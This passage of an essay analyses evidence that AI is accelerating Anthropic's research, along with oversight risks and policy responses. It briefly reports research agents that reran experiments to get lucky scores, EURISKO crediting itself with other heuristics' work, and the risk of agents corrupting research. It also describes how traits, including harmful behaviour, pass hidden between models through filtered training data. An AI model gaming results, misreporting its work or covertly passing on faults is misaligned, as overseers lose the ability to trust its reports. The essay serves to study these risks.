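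The result also depends on which models are included. METR included three that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, published before METR had those scores, reported a speed-up of 1.7. From the released models alone, a reader could reasonably see a single jump in April, with Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change in the slope.

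### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR estimated very roughly that 80 percent of the current acceleration came from using AI. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* mentions hiring as another possible cause, and METR thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025.

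The 80 percent refers to the increase in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would have been 1.18:

1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

METR's central figures imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is close to the 1.7 implied by the trade OpenAI's staff said they would accept. The agreement is encouraging but may be a coincidence, since the first figure concerns a company's pace and the second concerns the value of its staff.

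Anthropic and METR may have disagreed less about the facts than the headlines suggest. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Less than two months later, the headline of METR's report was that the pace had doubled. By the same calculation, with AI responsible for 80 percent of the increase, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before AI's own contribution doubled it. METR's range includes that figure, but its central estimate is well below it. thezvi also recalls that the September document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

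Some at METR drew stronger conclusions from the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works there but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and, as quoted in KSL, concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

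Outsiders can't resolve this because of Anthropic's redactions. According to Xataka, the cuts included estimates of the speed-up in training, forecasts for future models, analyses of several bottlenecks, and a breakdown of progress by computing power, data and algorithms. Anyone checking the 80 percent figure would need that breakdown most.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, said that many of its conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis. His worry about a roadmap is reasonable, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and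 METR itself called that less than ideal. Its judgement is more credible because its team had not expected a large acceleration and so was probably not looking for one.

### Where the index may mislead

METR gave reasons its estimate might be too high. La Nación's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the index relies on tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and that Anthropic may have sped up less on messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. But METR also thought it might be underestimating the effect of AI taking over more research tasks.

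Ramez Naam raises both doubts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders, which is easier than extending the lead. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. Their finding can hold even if METR is right about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

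Naam's main complaint is about the length of task that agents can manage. METR's chart of benchmark tasks shows Claude Mythos Preview succeeding 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person four hours. Naam calculates from OpenAI's records of real research work that an 80 percent success rate holds only for tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts the figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Google's data give about nine minutes. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may do the same task up to ten times faster. Naam thinks the gap is too wide for this to explain all of it, and that it is growing.

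This is a strong argument against using benchmark charts to forecast when agents will do months of research alone. It is a weaker argument against METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic, because staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. A tool that fails half the time on a three-hour task can still save hours if a person catches the failures quickly. The result also depends heavily on the required success rate. OpenAI's agents succeed almost half the time on two-to-four-hour tasks, so a 50 percent standard would give a task length of hours, while Naam's standard gives minutes.

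iXBT reports that OpenAI's leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch AI estimates that the field has improved by 14 points a year since late 2024, so OpenAI's pace is only about 17 percent faster, even though agents do a great deal of work there. The two indexes aren't identical, and most of the growth in OpenAI's use of agents came after May, too late to affect much of the period. Even so, the figures are some evidence against the view that heavy use of agents doubles a laboratory's pace.

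A new technique can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. People developed that technique when AI gave them much less help than it does now. Anthropic's first reasoning model appeared in February 2025, in the middle of the period METR used as its baseline, so that baseline mixes the older and newer kinds of progress.

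### Why a doubled pace can still fade

METR saw no clear sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. It concluded there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. This is a weaker claim than saying the acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue even if chips, staff and other outside inputs stopped growing.

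Suppose growth in those inputs is enough to bring 15 index points a year by itself, and AI returns a share g of each year's gain in the following year:

gain this year = gain from outside inputs + g × last year's gain

The table compares a loop that returns half of each gain with one that returns slightly more than all of it. Outside inputs stop growing after year 5 and contribute nothing from then on.

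| Year | Outside inputs | Gain with g = 0.5 | Gain with g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 22.5 | 31.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 26.3 | 49.7 |
| 4 | 15 | 28.1 | 69.6 |
| 5 | 15 | 29.1 | 91.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 14.5 | 100.7 |
| 7 | 0 | 7.3 | 110.8 |
| 8 | 0 | 3.6 | 121.9 |

The weaker loop settles at almost exactly twice the original pace. AI then accounts for half of all progress, but progress still dies away within a few years of the outside inputs levelling off. The stronger loop also reaches twice the original pace, in its second year, and then gets much faster. So a measured ratio of 1.9 fits either loop. A third or fourth yearly measurement would start to distinguish them, as long as no other cause changed the pace.

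Years 6 to 8 would be the clearest test. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but did not study a company whose compute had stopped growing.

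## What do people still do in the loop, and what would be lost without them?

If AI doubles a laboratory's pace, the people in charge have half as long to notice a mistake before they build the next system on top of it. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, thought this mismatch between human and machine speed was one of the chief dangers of machines that learn. He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but their criticism comes too late if the machine finishes its task first. He therefore wanted people's understanding of their machines to keep up with what the machines do.

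An off switch doesn't solve this problem, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator of a very fast machine to the patient with sound muscles who falls over because he gets no feedback from his legs. He also imagined a bottle factory set to produce as much as it can, which bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The size of the loss depends on both the speed and the delay:

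1,000 bottles a day × 180 days = 180,000 unsold bottles

10,000 bottles a day × 180 days = 1,800,000 unsold bottles

To keep the loss at 180,000, the owner of the faster factory would need the bad news within 18 days.

One of Wiener's examples was the checkers program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel. Samuel replied in *Science* that September: "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in the newsletter Pessimists Archive). He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by the programmer's rules (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

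Burck reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) that Samuel expected programs to one day modify their own rules and machines to design more powerful machines. But Samuel thought people would first have to understand how to instruct them, and that this understanding would keep people in control.

Samuel was right that a machine can do all this without a will of its own, but Wiener's argument doesn't assume that it has one. Instructions can have results the programmer didn't foresee, as Lenat found when a EURISKO heuristic began crediting itself with other heuristics' discoveries. Samuel's claim about understanding was stronger, but it is less convincing now that engineers train networks whose workings they understand only in part. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), Samuel called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", which was fair for the computers of the time. He also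 wrote there that Wiener had underrated computers in 1952 because Wiener couldn't foresee how fast and complex they would become, and the same growth has since weakened Samuel's own verdict.

### Who decides what

AI laboratories divide their work roughly between research scientists and research engineers. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the scientists' tasks include forming hypotheses, choosing among ideas and allocating computing power, while the engineers write code, fix bugs and keep experiments running. AI has taken over much more of the engineers' work than the scientists'. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, states that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

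Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its model research and development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. A person still decides what to ask for and whether to accept the result.

People already let models make some of the decisions about what to accept, though. Toner and colleagues report that developers use models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions. One company employee told them he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have made himself. That is probably also more than he could inspect closely.

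Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as agents join it. If 3,000 people supervised 300,000 agents, each person would have 100 agents and less than five minutes a day for each. Other models would have to do most of the supervising, and someone would have to decide how far to trust them.

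### What 25 researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about how they thought this would develop. The team invited 182 people and interviewed everyone who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

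Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a gradual path from coding assistants to systems that do research on their own. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can produce any number of ideas. The later shadow evaluations support their view, because the agents abandoned sensible hypotheses too early.

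One professor didn't expect people to keep even this role for long. Once people became the bottleneck, he said, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, though only two people clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Company researchers said they had watched earlier sceptical predictions fail. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who expect automated research are also more likely to join AI companies, and those companies have investors to impress, so either group's confidence is weak evidence by itself.

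These numbers can't be generalized to the whole field. Field and colleagues found ten of the 25 interviewees through personal connections and recommendations, and people who worry about automated research were probably more willing to spend an hour discussing it. The interviews also took place before most of the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic, so some of the doubters may have changed their minds.

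### Why more evidence may not end the argument

In July 2025 CSET held a closed workshop on the same subject, with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues, who wrote it up, found that participants kept talking past each other because they had different expectations of how automation would proceed.

| Picture | What AI takes over | What happens to progress | What is left for people |
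|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A growing share, then everything | It keeps accelerating | Almost nothing |
| Fizzle | A growing share | It levels off early, because extra research yields too little | Less and less |
| Amdahl's law | Only certain kinds of work | The remaining work limits it | The work AI can't do |
| Expanding pie | Existing tasks, while new ones keep appearing | It may be very fast | New kinds of work |

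Amdahl's law is the rule that limited the speed-up in the earlier example of the 100-day project.

Each side can explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. When models in 2025 had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could call this a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software that would soon improve. Similarly, if AI's share of research tasks rose from 50 to 80 percent, one side would expect AI to take over the rest. The other would reply that AI had taken the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and that its progress would soon stall. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

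That may be a little too pessimistic, because the four pictures differ in ways an observer could check. The expanding pie looks more plausible if researchers keep having to learn new kinds of work, and Amdahl's law does if the same few tasks remain the bottleneck year after year. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking such changes, along with how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed and how many improvements would list an AI as first author. At the time of the workshop, they knew of no benchmark for having research ideas or setting a research direction. The shadow evaluations and Epoch's InnovationEval have since begun to measure the ability to have research ideas.

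### Faults that pass from model to model

One reason to keep people in the loop is to stop a fault in one model from reaching the next, but reading the training data may not be enough to do this. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a small OpenAI model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model that hadn't been given the owl instruction had no similar effect.

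The result was more worrying when the teacher model had learned harmful behaviour from training on insecure code. Students trained on its filtered output gave harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10 percent of the time, while the original model never did.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and learning to love owls has shifted the teacher's weights by Δ. If the output is just the input x multiplied by the weights and added up, the teacher's and student's outputs differ by Δ·x. A training step of size η then has these effects:

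change in the student's weights = η(Δ·x)x

movement in the direction of Δ = η(Δ·x)²

A square can't be negative, so copying the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher's altered weights or leaves it no further away. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for a single small training step in a neural network. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, the guarantee no longer holds, and in their experiments the owl preference generally didn't pass between unrelated models.

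This limits the danger, but laboratories often train a new model from the same starting point as the one that produced its data. The experiments are also somewhat artificial, because Cloud and colleagues introduced the traits deliberately and knew what to test for. Asking the student model about animals revealed the fault at once, whereas reading the numbers would not have. A laboratory that didn't know what to ask would have more trouble finding such a fault.

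Faults can also enter through the research itself. OpenAI has publicly warned that a model doing AI research could corrupt the results people rely on. The agents that reran experiments until they got a lucky score have already done a mild version of this, though they showed no sign of a larger plan. Sarma and colleagues add that research agents inside a laboratory have an insider's access to its code, data and models, so an outsider who compromised an agent could subtly influence future systems.

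### Losing the ability to check

People can catch such faults only if they understand the work, and they usually learn to check work by doing it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and chose at random who could use an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent and those without it averaged 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

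People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do well on the quiz, while those who had it write all the code did badly. But Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to use it in these ways, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

The study measured what beginners learned in about an hour, so it can't show that experienced researchers lose skills they already have. Some skills can also be lost with little harm, as few programmers today can write machine instructions by hand, but compilers are reliable. Losing the ability to judge an agent's research report could do more harm, because no fixed rule determines whether its conclusion is right.

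Even a modest loss of skill can let many more errors through. If a reviewer who recognises 90 of 100 errors slips to recognising 75, the number missed rises from 10 to 25. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether companies lay off junior engineers and hire senior scientists instead. That could save a company money for years, but fewer people there would be learning the skills its future reviewers need.

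### Progress behind closed doors

People outside a company can't check work they don't know about. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by leading laboratories on how much of their research AI performs, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much improvement comes from AI's ideas. METR's study of Anthropic has since filled part of that gap, as have OpenAI's figures on its research tasks, but both depended on what the companies agreed to publish.

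The gap may widen if companies keep their best research models to themselves. Field and colleagues write in their summary that 17 of their 25 interviewees expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal use. In their detailed results, only half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts, so the reasons people gave are more useful than the exact counts.

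In 12 interviews, competition was given as a reason to keep a model that speeds up AI research in-house, because selling it would also speed up a company's rivals. Ten interviews mentioned limited computing power, since chips that are serving customers can't run experiments. But ten also mentioned financial pressure to release. A startup founder pointed out that the laboratories have to raise billions of dollars a year and need growing revenue to do it. A company could respond to the pressures on both sides by selling a weaker version and keeping the strongest model for its own researchers.

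Toner and colleagues describe the worst case as a "major strategic surprise", in which research speeds up enormously inside a company and outsiders notice only when the resulting systems start to act in the world.

### Slow down, carry on or report

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies asked governments to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for something similar in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between countries, and he committed Anthropic to the first.

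The best argument for pacing, Wiener's, is that laws, safety tests and human understanding don't speed up just because research does, so waiting for clear signs of danger may mean waiting too long. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that research gets faster as AI does more of it, and called the attempt to automate it fully "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Governments have a role because a company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival.

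President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need one, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. The best argument against a slowdown is that it would certainly delay useful work, in medicine for example, while the danger it is meant to prevent may never occur. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, notes that people have for years used each generation of models to help build the next. Rules would also constrain the companies and countries that obey them more than those that don't. Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back a model without a general slowdown, but only if it notices the problem and is willing to lose time.

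Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a compromise in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Governments would first decide at what point automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies could continue as before until they passed that point. Governments would then give them incentives to move resources from their riskiest research towards safer automation or wider use of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that even this would do more good than harm, since a government might carry it out badly.

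Choosing the threshold would be hard. A benchmark score is easy to measure, but a model might reach it without being dangerous. There is no agreed test for "autonomous self-improvement", which is closer to the actual worry. One person Field and colleagues interviewed said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. Others thought enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance.

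Reporting duties avoid some of this difficulty, because the information would be useful whether progress accelerates sharply or slows down. OpenAI, RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute have argued for them. IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, to report incidents and to protect whistleblowers. It also wants at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so that the government has people who can understand the reports. Most of the people Field and colleagues interviewed favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds.

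Companies can reasonably object that detailed reports would help their competitors, as Anthropic did when it defended its redactions. Confidential reports to a government body would address much of that objection, though the public would then have to trust the body. Reports also arrive late. If a laboratory that reports yearly doubles its pace, regulators would need a report every six months to avoid falling further behind.
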